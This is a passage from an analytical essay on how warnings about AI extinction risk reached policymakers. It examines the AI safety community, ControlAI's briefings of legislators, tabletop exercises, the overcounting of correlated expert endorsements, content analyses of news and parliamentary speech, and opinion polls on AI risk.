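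The researchers examined four activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Ahmed described the work in more detail on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink. The researchers started in 2022 with grants from the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed before his company collapsed, and with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Ahmed also interviewed people in the field.

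Ahmed and colleagues found that recruitment and research support each other in the AI safety community. In their paper's opening example, a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows the debates on the forums. The student then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. Ahmed and colleagues wrote that much of this research appears without peer review because members think the problem is urgent, and that members build on one another's work very quickly. Members eventually spread out across technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gives the community continuing influence on public debate.

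When FTX went bankrupt, the community suddenly lost one of its richest donors. The paper reports that the community was "still going strong" afterwards, so it did not depend on a single fund. Its remaining donors included Open Philanthropy.

The study has two main limits as evidence about policy. It describes one community without comparing it with another, such as academic economists, who also share textbooks, send former students into government and trust colleagues they know. It also does not trace any particular decision to the community. Ahmed openly criticizes the field and told the podcast that ChatGPT's public release was a "marketing stunt". But she found most of the people she interviewed "very earnest", and insiders have made some of the same complaints.

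*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, asked what mistakes their community had made. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, their answers included being insular, relying too much on theoretical arguments, neglecting policy and not thinking independently. The interviewees were few and perhaps unrepresentative, but they had no obvious reason to make their own field look bad.

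Working outside universities let AI safety researchers avoid some of academia's "baggage", as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* puts it, but they may also have lost some of its strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that researchers publish their materials and the results of attempts to find faults in their work. Officials could then check a claim without knowing which researchers are respected on which forums.

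### Briefing legislators in person

Campaigners have published unusually frank accounts of taking these ideas to legislators' offices. One advocate's meetings with congressional staff in 2023 mostly got staffers to think about AI more and to raise it on their offices' internal lists of priorities. The advocate did not claim to have changed any votes. Someone with experience of Washington replied that a priority list may have a hundred items on it, and that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen.

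*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes ControlAI's meetings between late 2024 and May 2025 with members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". An MP has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, and a member of the Lords may have none. At the end of the meetings, ControlAI asked legislators to support its campaign publicly, which outsiders can verify, and one in three did.

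If she tells a legislator that AI could cause extinction, the legislator asks how, and she has to prove it. So she reads out the 2023 extinction statement and hands over the list of signatories. She describes legislators scanning the list and saying, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." After that, they are ready to hear an explanation. She also brings newspaper articles, which legislators often ask to keep.

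The campaign then grew quickly. García Martínez reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had doubled her number of meetings. By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 of them at Westminster, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza and a co-author. About 48.5 per cent of politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. The writers disclose that they belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff.

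The signatures are public, so they are better evidence than a campaigner's sense that a meeting went well. But legislators who agree to a 45-minute briefing on the dangers of AI are probably more receptive than those who ignore the invitation. Signatories also ask the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which a Labour MP could do without going beyond existing party policy. The statement's claim that superintelligence would "compromise national and global security" goes further, and is the better test of whether a signatory's views had changed.

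Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and one of the signatories, proposed an amendment in March 2026 that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI had input into the draft, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment. Sobel later introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The law firm adds that bills introduced by individual members without government backing very rarely become law. Kamal Ahmed reported in *Fortune* (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026) that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading ControlAI's push in Parliament.

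lgonza and a co-author compared the speed of ControlAI's campaign with that of eight others. ControlAI gained almost eight signatories a month, about twice the rate of Zero Hour, a climate campaign that had 246 parliamentary supporters after five and a half years. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask is a more useful comparison because it shows what a campaign needs to do besides collect signatures. It persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs and got 412 MPs to sign a motion, and a climate law passed three and a half years after the campaign began.

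ControlAI has mostly reached backbenchers, while the AI industry meets ministers. The same post counts at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. A meeting does not prove influence, but ministers can change policy, which backbenchers usually cannot do.

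### Playing through a scenario

Some groups ask officials to act out a scenario instead of reading it. In a tabletop exercise on AI, players take roles such as the American president, the Chinese leadership, the head of an AI company and sometimes the AI itself. A facilitator describes the situation, and the players negotiate and announce their actions. The facilitator works out the consequences and moves the story forward, perhaps by several months. After a few hours, the players discuss what went wrong. The AI Futures Project has run exercises based on its scenarios with people from universities, technology and public policy.

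An exercise has an advantage over an essay because the player acting as president has to decide whether to slow down while someone across the table announces that China is still building. Vance raised this problem, and a reader can agree that a president should slow down without resolving it.

Players may mistake a vivid experience for evidence. Carroll found that imagining an event can make it seem more likely, and players spend an afternoon imagining a catastrophe. No published study seems to compare officials who played an AI exercise with similar officials who did not, so claims about the exercises' effects depend on the impressions of organisers and players.

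Military war games suggest that even a very vivid warning may not change policymakers' decisions. In September 1964, senior American officials and officers played Sigma II-64, a game in which bombing North Vietnam failed to stop the insurgency in the South. The United States nevertheless began a sustained bombing campaign the following March.

Exercises also supply material for new texts. *AI 2027* drew on earlier exercises, and people now take part in exercises based on it. If the same group of specialists writes the scenario, runs the exercise and provides many of the players, an exercise that ends the same way as the scenario does not independently confirm it.

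### Ten endorsements from one source

In a small expert network, an official may get the same warning from a think tank, an aide, a newsletter and a signed statement, and take it more seriously each time. That is reasonable only to the extent that the sources reached their conclusions independently.

Suppose an official gives a claim about AI a 20 per cent chance of being true, so the odds are 1 to 4. Ten experts then endorse it. Each expert endorses 70 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, so one endorsement multiplies the odds by 7/3. If all ten studied the question independently, their endorsements together multiply the odds by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800, and the official should be 99.9 per cent sure. If instead one expert studied the question and the other nine repeated the answer, the ten endorsements multiply the odds by 7/3 only once, and the probability is 37 per cent.

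Real experts are usually somewhere in between. Suppose each of the ten follows the same admired essayist 80 per cent of the time and judges alone otherwise, and the essayist is no more reliable than they are. The chance that all ten endorse the claim is

- if it is true: 0.7 × 0.94¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.14¹⁰ ≈ 0.377
- if it is false: 0.3 × 0.86¹⁰ + 0.7 × 0.06¹⁰ ≈ 0.066

In each line, the first term covers the case where the essayist endorses the claim, and the second covers the case where the essayist does not. Dividing one result by the other gives 5.7, which raises the probability to 59 per cent. Two fully independent experts would have raised it to 58 per cent, so the other eight endorsements add almost nothing.

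A similar rule applies to averages, such as the mean p(doom) of a group. If n people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) people with independent errors.

| Correlation between errors | Ten people count as | A hundred people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
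| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Nobody knows how strongly the views of AI risk specialists are correlated. But even with a correlation of 0.2, ninety more people would add only about as much information as one independent person.

The materials ControlAI uses show how overlapping sources can look independent without any dishonesty. To persuade legislators that people could lose control of AI, García Martínez recommends citing the International AI Safety Report of 2025 and a speech by Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. In the passage she quotes, Kyle was citing the same report. Yoshua Bengio, who led the report, is also one of the first names she points out on the extinction statement. The report drew on many other experts, so it is much more than Bengio's opinion, but a legislator who treats the report, Kyle and Bengio as three separate authorities is overcounting.

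ControlAI's statement begins by citing the extinction statement, so the 125 legislators who signed ControlAI's were partly endorsing the earlier signatories' judgement. ControlAI then tells politicians in Canada, Germany and the United States that dozens of British legislators recognise the risk. The Canadian Parliament later held hearings, which ControlAI credits to its own work. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea Miotti names seven of the witnesses, including himself, a colleague and Connor Leahy, who leads ControlAI's work in the United States. Two more came from the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and one from the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. The seven may all be right, but their testimony did not come from seven separate investigations.

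People can also agree because they have looked at the same good evidence. Ten doctors who examine the same X-ray will usually give the same diagnosis, and it will usually be correct. In such cases, an official would learn more by checking the quality of the evidence than by asking another expert.

It helps to ask people for their own reasoning before they hear the group's. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* asked specialists to answer from their own understanding and not defer to others, and their answers were more divided than outsiders might have expected. An official can also give more weight to people who had a reason to take the opposite view, such as a chip maker who supports limits on chips or a safety researcher who thinks extinction is unlikely.

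Researchers could measure part of the overlap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps 4,564 authors of papers on AI safety and AI ethics and links those who have written papers together. A similar map of the people who signed a letter or testified at a hearing would show roughly how many separate groups they came from. It would also need to include funders and employers, since people can depend on the same one without having written a paper together.

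Agreement among opponents of regulation deserves the same discount. Andreessen, Krishnan and Sacks, who all told Washington that the danger was exaggerated, came from the same small world of venture capital. Similarly, if fifty AI companies tell a minister that rules would drive investment abroad, they may all be repeating a single argument.

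## Counts of news coverage and official speech

Newspapers repeat one another too, so one warning about AI can appear on dozens of news sites. Researchers measure this coverage with content analysis: they collect a large set of texts, sort them into categories and count the texts in each. This can show how much of the news about AI concerns extinction and whether politicians use the same language, but not who read the articles or believed them.

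### Extinction as a share of AI news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides the broadest count. The researchers collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI, published by 168 news sites in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to pick out 16,312 articles that reported some harm, and to summarise and categorise each harm.

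| Harm | Share of articles reporting any harm |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, such as lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% |
| Loss of privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

"Existential risk" here covers extinction, loss of control over AI, and AI whose aims conflict with human interests. It appeared in about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 per cent of the AI articles collected. Economic harm appeared three and a half times as often. On these figures, talk of extinction did not drown out present harms in the press, as critics of the 2023 letters had feared it would.

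The percentages are rough. Two people who sorted a test set of 1,060 harms agreed almost perfectly, but GPT-4o matched them much less well, with an F1 score of 0.60. This score combines precision (the share of items put in a category that belong there) with recall (the share of items belonging in a category that were put there), and a perfect score is 1. Errors of this size could not turn 7 per cent into 25, but they could easily reverse the order of two categories a percentage point or two apart.

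The choice of outlets may matter more. Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, largely because of paywalls. Ian Hogarth's essay appeared in the *Financial Times*, Vance's remarks about *AI 2027* in *The New York Times*, and the exclusive on Jacob Coxon's resignation in the *Wall Street Journal*, and all three newspapers charge readers. A sample of free websites therefore underrepresents the newspapers that officials are most likely to read. It also gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item, whereas McCombs and Shaw distinguished between the two in 1968.

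### Differences between countries and outlets

Existential risk took up 9.0 per cent of the harm coverage in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7 per cent in North America. Its share was lowest in Africa. Worldwide, right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent compared with 6.8 per cent). The figure for right-leaning outlets in Oceania was 23.1 per cent, but the sample had very few articles from them, and three articles out of thirteen would give the same percentage.

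*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second paper by the same three researchers, compares news coverage in six countries. Articles about inequality, jobs and the environment made up 44.6 per cent of the coverage of AI harms in South Africa, 36.8 per cent in Britain and 25.1 per cent in Israel. Deliberate misuse of AI made up slightly more of the British coverage, at 38.0 per cent.

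The second paper has no separate category for extinction. The nearest is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which accounts for 20.0 per cent of the American articles, about three times the share that the first paper gives existential risk in North America. The share is larger because the category also includes chatbots that work badly. Within it, right-leaning American outlets ran stories about AI annihilating humankind, and left-leaning ones ran stories about ChatGPT's weak safeguards. People who disagree about whether the press is obsessed with doom could therefore quote either 20 per cent or 2.8 per cent, though both figures come from the same team and an overlapping set of articles.

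Both papers count only harms, so neither can measure coverage of writers such as Andreessen who reject the alarm. Other schemes would allow it. The University of Stuttgart's *What are the dominant narratives about generative AI?* (2024) lists both an existential narrative and an "effective accelerationist" one, which holds that the benefits of rapid development outweigh minimal risks. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans used software to find recurring topics in newspaper articles and tweets from 2018 to 2024, and interviewed AI professionals about them. They identified three main debates, and whether to slow AI down or speed it up is a central part of one. Counting both sides of that debate would be fairer than counting warnings alone.

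### Tone and sources

News about AI used to be mostly favourable. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Newspaper headlines became more negative after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to a study described in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025).

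*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in the United States, Britain and India. Software labelled every sentence that mentioned AI with the kind of situation it described, such as a warning. After the launch, coverage rose tenfold and linked AI more closely with dangers and risks. Regular readers would have come across far more warnings even if the share of articles about danger had stayed the same.

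"Danger" is a much broader category than extinction, and one of the paper's example sentences is about artists who warn against using AI-generated images. The second six months ended on 31 May 2023, so they include the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article, Hogarth's essay and the first two days of the extinction statement. Comparing the two half-years can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of these texts. Monthly figures might, if the share of danger stories stayed level until late March and then jumped.

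Ryazanov and colleagues found that coverage focused increasingly on experts and political leaders. The experts were already a small group before ChatGPT. The paper cites a study of 30 years of American and British news in which ten researchers received 70 per cent of the attention given to AI scholars, and only 6 per cent of the experts were women. Readers who see the same few names in every newspaper may overestimate how many people agree, as legislators can when endorsements overlap.

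*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) looked at who writes opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers. Of the 318 pieces that used the term between 2000 and October 2023, the researchers kept the 74 that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14, and people from non-governmental organisations 10. The other four had authors from both companies and universities. Three of the researchers read the texts themselves, after a language model proved unreliable at classifying risk. They found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, although the pause letter had drawn attention to long-term ones.

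Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics, not politicians, are leading the Swedish debate. But their count shows only who writes opinion pieces, and politicians can also raise a subject in parliament, in interviews or on social media.

### Speeches in parliaments

No published study seems to have counted how often "AGI", "superintelligence", "extinction" or "loss of control" appear in the US Congressional Record, congressional hearings, Hansard (the record of debates in the British Parliament), legislators' social media posts or national AI strategies. Claims that officials began to talk about extinction because of a particular text therefore depend on selected quotations.

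The nearest substitute is a study of parliamentary speeches about AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States and Britain, from January 2023 to April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation in many languages, then used a language model to identify which of the 19,411 matching speeches concerned work. The model's labels matched a human coder's on 97.8 per cent of a test set.

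Speeches that used the AI terms rose from 1.06 per cent of the total in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in early 2026. Among these speeches, the share about work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent. All other AI topics, including defence, copyright, deepfakes and extinction, together made up about 1.1 per cent of all speeches in early 2026, so extinction was a minor subject in these chambers even after three years of well-known warnings.

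Of the speakers' proposed responses to AI's effects on work, 55.2 per cent were to promote or invest in AI, and 21.8 per cent were to regulate or restrict it. Parties of the radical left were the clearest supporters of restriction. The radical right mostly described AI as an opportunity, much as mainstream conservatives did.

The study covers debates in the main chamber of each lower house, so it leaves out the US Senate and all committee hearings. It also ends before September 2026. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six hearings that the Senate Judiciary Committee or one of its subcommittees held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Its author grouped passages into recurring themes, which is a good way to find assumptions that witnesses share but doesn't produce frequencies to compare with other years.

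The informal LessWrong post *what washington says about agi* tried to cover every member of Congress. One language model searched for each member's public statements on AI and another scored them, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. The models found no substantial statement from 151 members, and the author judged that roughly 20 took AGI seriously.

About a third of the members on that list seem to worry mainly about losing a race to China. Some of the quotations do not mention AGI. One representative is on the list for saying that AI will probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century, a claim Narayanan and Kapoor could accept. The author checked only some of the scores and warns that they are noisy. The post is a useful collection of quotations, but a stricter definition could change its total of 20 a good deal.

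### What a keyword finds

Counts from simple searches depend on small decisions about which terms to include and how to treat repeated mentions. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in the Congressional Record, but not the abbreviations "AI" and "ML". It counted each term once per event, such as a debate or the reading of a bill, however often speakers used it. An hour-long debate on AI therefore counted the same as a passing reference, and a speech that used only the abbreviation "AI" didn't count.

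"Existential" is an especially unreliable keyword. A publisher may call AI an existential threat to local newspapers, and a senator may call competition with China existential, without thinking that AI could kill anyone. A keyword search can just as easily miss a relevant text. The Bletchley Declaration warns of catastrophic harm but contains neither "existential" nor "extinction".

At a House hearing on 25 June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix*, described the film's "rogue AI army" as a form of AGI, and then warned that China was trying to dominate AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). A keyword search would count this as a mention of AGI but would not show whether he feared the machines or the Chinese government. At the same hearing, Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether a country could lose control of its own AI. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to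 AGI* quotes her calling superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now", where she plainly means "existential" literally.

Keyword searches also count mockery as concern. In 2023, a reporter read the White House press secretary Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth will die. The people in the room laughed, but a search of the official transcript would still find the prediction. Language models can do better than keywords if they are given enough of the text. *Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) gives a model the title of a parliamentary debate and one sentence from it, and asks whether the sentence frames AI in a particular way, but one sentence may not show that the speaker is joking or quoting an opponent.

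Even a good classifier can overcount a rare subject. Suppose 100 of 10,000 speeches on AI are about extinction. The classifier correctly flags 90 of them, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 198 speeches. It flags 288 speeches in total, almost three times the true number, and fewer than a third of those are about extinction.

Duplicates cause a similar problem in news counts. Ryazanov and colleagues discarded 4,827 of the 15,539 items they retrieved because they were identical or nearly identical to others. Some duplicates appeared because the searches overlapped, and others because sites republish articles. If 40 sites carry one agency story about extinction and the same sites publish 60 original stories about jobs, extinction makes up 40 per cent of the articles but less than 2 per cent of the distinct stories. The share of articles is better for estimating what readers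 saw, and the share of distinct stories is better for estimating how many journalists chose to write about the subject.

### Whether politicians follow the news

Agenda-setting theory predicts that coverage comes before political attention. Researchers test this with time series, which are counts taken at regular intervals, by asking whether last week's news helps predict this week's speeches. A basic version of the test is

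Sₜ = a + b·Sₜ₋₁ + c·Nₜ₋₁ + error,

where Sₜ is the number of speeches in week t and Nₜ₋₁ is the number of news stories the week before. Including the previous week's speeches, Sₜ₋₁, allows for the tendency of a busy week to follow another. If c is clearly above zero, the news helps to predict the speeches. Researchers then swap the two series to see whether speeches also predict news. Economists call this kind of prediction Granger causality, a misleading name, because one thing can predict another without causing it.

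The following counts are invented. They show stories and speeches about AI and extinction over eight weeks.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News stories | 20 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Speeches | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

From week 2 on, each week's number of speeches is exactly a tenth of the previous week's number of news stories. The correlation between speeches and the previous week's news is therefore +1, compared with +0.26 for news in the same week. The correlation between news and the previous week's speeches is −0.21. A researcher would conclude that politicians' speeches follow the news.

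But suppose a company released an alarming new model at the start of week 3. Journalists wrote about it at once, while legislators heard about it directly from the company but could not speak until their chamber met in week 4. The counts would be the same even if no legislator had read any of the news stories. Adding the release to the equation would not help much, because with only one release, its delayed effect on speeches could not be distinguished from an effect of the news.

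In May 2023, the British government spoke of existential threats shortly before the extinction statement made headlines. In weekly counts, official language would seem to lead the news, though the heads of the same companies took part in both. Announcements can also make news coverage seem to lead official speech. If newspapers preview a minister's speech on Friday and the minister gives it on Monday, the coverage comes first even though the speech caused it.

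Weekly counts are too coarse to show the order of events like those of September 2026, when a post, a television interview and the first calls for action in Congress came within two days. Hourly data would show the order, but not whether the legislators were reacting to Coxon, to the coverage of him or to the break-in at Hugging Face.

Bruinsma and colleagues cite research on subjects other than AI. British work suggests that the national media tended to lead, but that politicians and journalists also influenced each other. In a Swedish study, heavy coverage made issues seem more important to the public over time, while issues with little coverage showed no such effect. At 2.8 per cent of AI articles, coverage of extinction before 2025 may have been too light to have much effect of this kind.

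A stronger test would use weeks when AI coverage changed for reasons unrelated to AI. If a war or a royal funeral pushed AI out of the newspapers and legislators kept talking about extinction at the same rate, news coverage was probably not sustaining that talk. No published study seems to have tried this for AI risk.

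## Opinion polls and surveys of officials

If a text about AI risk influenced politicians through public opinion, people's beliefs or level of concern should have changed after it spread. Pollsters can only detect a change by asking the same question before and after, and few have done so. According to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, most surveys on AI capture a single point in time. The exceptions it lists include two recurring YouGov surveys, one on fear of losing work to automation and one on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. YouGov has also repeated a question about extinction.

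### Concern about extinction since 2023

On 3 April 2023, YouGov first asked American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). Of the 20,810 respondents, 46 per cent were concerned, 19 per cent very and 27 per cent somewhat. YouGov repeated the question with 1,989 adults that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024 with matching wording, probably from the same series, and YouGov (2025) gives figures for March and June 2025.

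| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Well-known texts since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | Pause letter (first survey) |
| November 2023 | 43% | Extinction statement |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | *Situational Awareness* |
| March 2025 | 37% | None |
| June 2025 | 43% | *AI 2027* |

The series started too late to measure the effect of the pause letter, which newspapers had reported five days before the first survey. Concern then fell by ten points in 20 months, despite the extinction statement, the Bletchley summit and *Situational Awareness*. It might have fallen further without them, but they did not produce a lasting rise. This is unsurprising for Aschenbrenner's essay, since few voters read anything that long about AI.

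Concern rose again between March and June 2025, and *AI 2027* came out in between. Part of any such change may be sampling error, which arises because a pollster questions a sample and not the whole country. The margin of error is the distance within which a poll should come of the true figure 19 times out of 20. When someone compares two separate polls, both contribute error, and the margin for the change is

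m = √(m₁² + m₂²).

YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its June survey. If the March survey was equally precise, the margin for the change is √(16 + 16), or about 5.7 points. The six-point rise could therefore be anything from 0.3 to 11.7 points, which barely excludes zero. Rounding could also matter. If the unrounded results were 37.4 and 42.6 per cent, the rise was 5.2 points, which is within the margin. The earlier ten-point fall is much more certain, because the first survey was so large that almost all the error comes from the second.

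Even if the rise was real, *AI 2027* is a doubtful explanation for it. A scenario about extinction should have increased concern about extinction more than concern about everyday harms. But over the same three months, the shares of people who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of creativity and fewer face-to-face conversations each rose by five points. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose by seven. Either Americans were becoming more negative about AI in general, or YouGov's June sample happened to be more pessimistic.

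YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while the figure for conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. The difference is surprising because most of the famous warnings came from scientists and company executives, who were not addressing one party. People may have taken their cue from politicians they trust, which would fit Katz's account of opinion leaders better than a direct effect of any text. Liberals may also have come to distrust AI executives who were close to President Trump. Comparing 2023 with 2026 can't show which explanation is right, or when the two groups began to diverge.

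### Awareness and general mood

Pew Research Center (2026) has tracked how much Americans have heard about AI, the first step from exposure to decision. The share who had heard or read "a lot" was 26 per cent in December 2022, 33 per cent in August 2023, 40 per cent in August 2024 and 47 per cent in June 2025. It rose by seven points in each interval, the first of which included the open letters, the second *Situational Awareness* and the third *AI 2027*. This steady rise suggests that people learned about AI from products and everyday news, though surveys this far apart would miss a jump that lasted a few weeks. In February 2026 the figure was 48 per cent, but Pew had shortened the question by then, so the apparent levelling off may not be real.

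Public opinion of AI worsened well before September 2026. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become more negative about AI that year after two years of improving attitudes, during which both of the long texts from former OpenAI employees appeared. Nearly four in ten now thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 per cent in 2025, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In a Quinnipiac University poll in March, 55 per cent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, as Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported.

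Worry about jobs is an obvious reason for the change, and it can make people much more hostile to AI without any thought of extinction. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 65 per cent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, and only 18 per cent expected an increase.

Some measures hardly changed. In the late 2024 survey, 53 per cent of respondents said they felt cautious about advances in AI, and 54 per cent told YouGov (2026) the same in spring 2026.

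### Before and after the September warnings

Reuters and Ipsos asked the same question before and after Jacob Coxon's resignation post. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 36 per cent of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society in August 2026, and 39 per cent in a poll that ended on 20 September. Reuters had not recorded a higher figure since it began asking in March. The September poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had a similar margin, the margin for the change is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2 points, so the share may have risen by seven points or not at all.

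The same poll found that 69 per cent of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The warnings had therefore reached most of the public within two weeks, which very few pieces of writing do, but general opinion of AI had changed little or not at all. The question may have been too broad to detect the warnings' effect. Someone who already disliked AI because of data centres could have started worrying about extinction that month and still given the same answer.

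Most of the other autumn polls have no earlier results to compare with. In May, CBS and YouGov asked about jobs and about whether government policy would ensure the proper use of AI. Two-thirds of respondents doubted that it would, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). In September, CBS and YouGov asked whether AI models would act on their own to harm people. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried about this and wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The May poll had no question about autonomous harm, so the two polls can't show whether the worry was new.

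Comparing polls from different pollsters is not a reliable way to track changes in opinion. In May, 71 per cent of Americans told the Economist and YouGov that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in October that 64 per cent thought so in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Anyone who treated the two polls as one series would conclude, without good evidence, that the September warnings had made Americans less worried.

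Pollsters who have no data from before a warning can still ask people whether it affected them. Opinium did this in Britain in September, and LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports that almost one in four adults said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of the warnings. About a third of those aged 18 to 34 said so. People are poor judges of why their habits change, and some may have wanted to sound prudent. The companies' usage records for the weeks before and after the post would be much better evidence.

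Interviewing the same people twice is a better design for a poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in February or March. Because most people give similar answers each time, much of the sampling error cancels out. The approximate margin for a change is

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)(1 − r)d / n),

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of people, r is the correlation between each person's two answers, and d is an allowance for weighting, which was 1.67 in this survey. For an answer that 40 per cent of people give, two separate samples of 1,241 would have a margin of about 5.0 points (r = 0). If r is 0.7, interviewing the same people twice reduces it to about 2.7 points, enough to detect a three-point change like the one Reuters found.

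The Annenberg interviews ended on 19 July, so another round after 8 September would allow a before-and-after comparison. But that comparison could not separate the effect of Coxon's post from that of Dario Amodei's essay four days later or the news about Hugging Face. To separate them, researchers would have to randomly assign what each person reads.

### Why the percentages differ

In autumn 2026, polls put the share of Americans who thought AI might destroy humanity at either a third or nearly two-thirds. The higher figure comes from a Politico poll conducted by Public First and described in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The lower one comes from a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Earlier in the year, the online magazine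 The Argument had put the share at 27 per cent, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). In another survey, YouGov asked about the danger from "a technology" without specifying AI.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 18 February–1 March | 2,177 adult citizens | How concerned they were that a technology would end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
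| Quinnipiac | Published 30 March | US adults | Whether AI would do more harm or good in their daily lives | 55% more harm |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity was to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | How great a risk there was of advanced AI destroying humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| AP-NORC | Published October | US adults | Whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed | 64% too fast |
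| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | How great the risk of human extinction was from the growth of AI | 33% high |

Politico's 63 per cent is higher than ABC's 33 per cent mostly because it includes people who saw a moderate risk. It combines the 17 per cent who thought the destruction of humanity almost certain, the 20 per cent who called the risk significant and the 26 per cent who called it moderate. Without the moderate group, the total is 37 per cent, close to ABC's figure for people who saw a high risk.

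Someone who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone might reasonably call that a moderate risk, given what is at stake, but not a high one, and would not call extinction likely. Her answers would be consistent, but they would place her in Politico's 63 per cent and not in ABC's 33 per cent or The Argument's 27 per cent.

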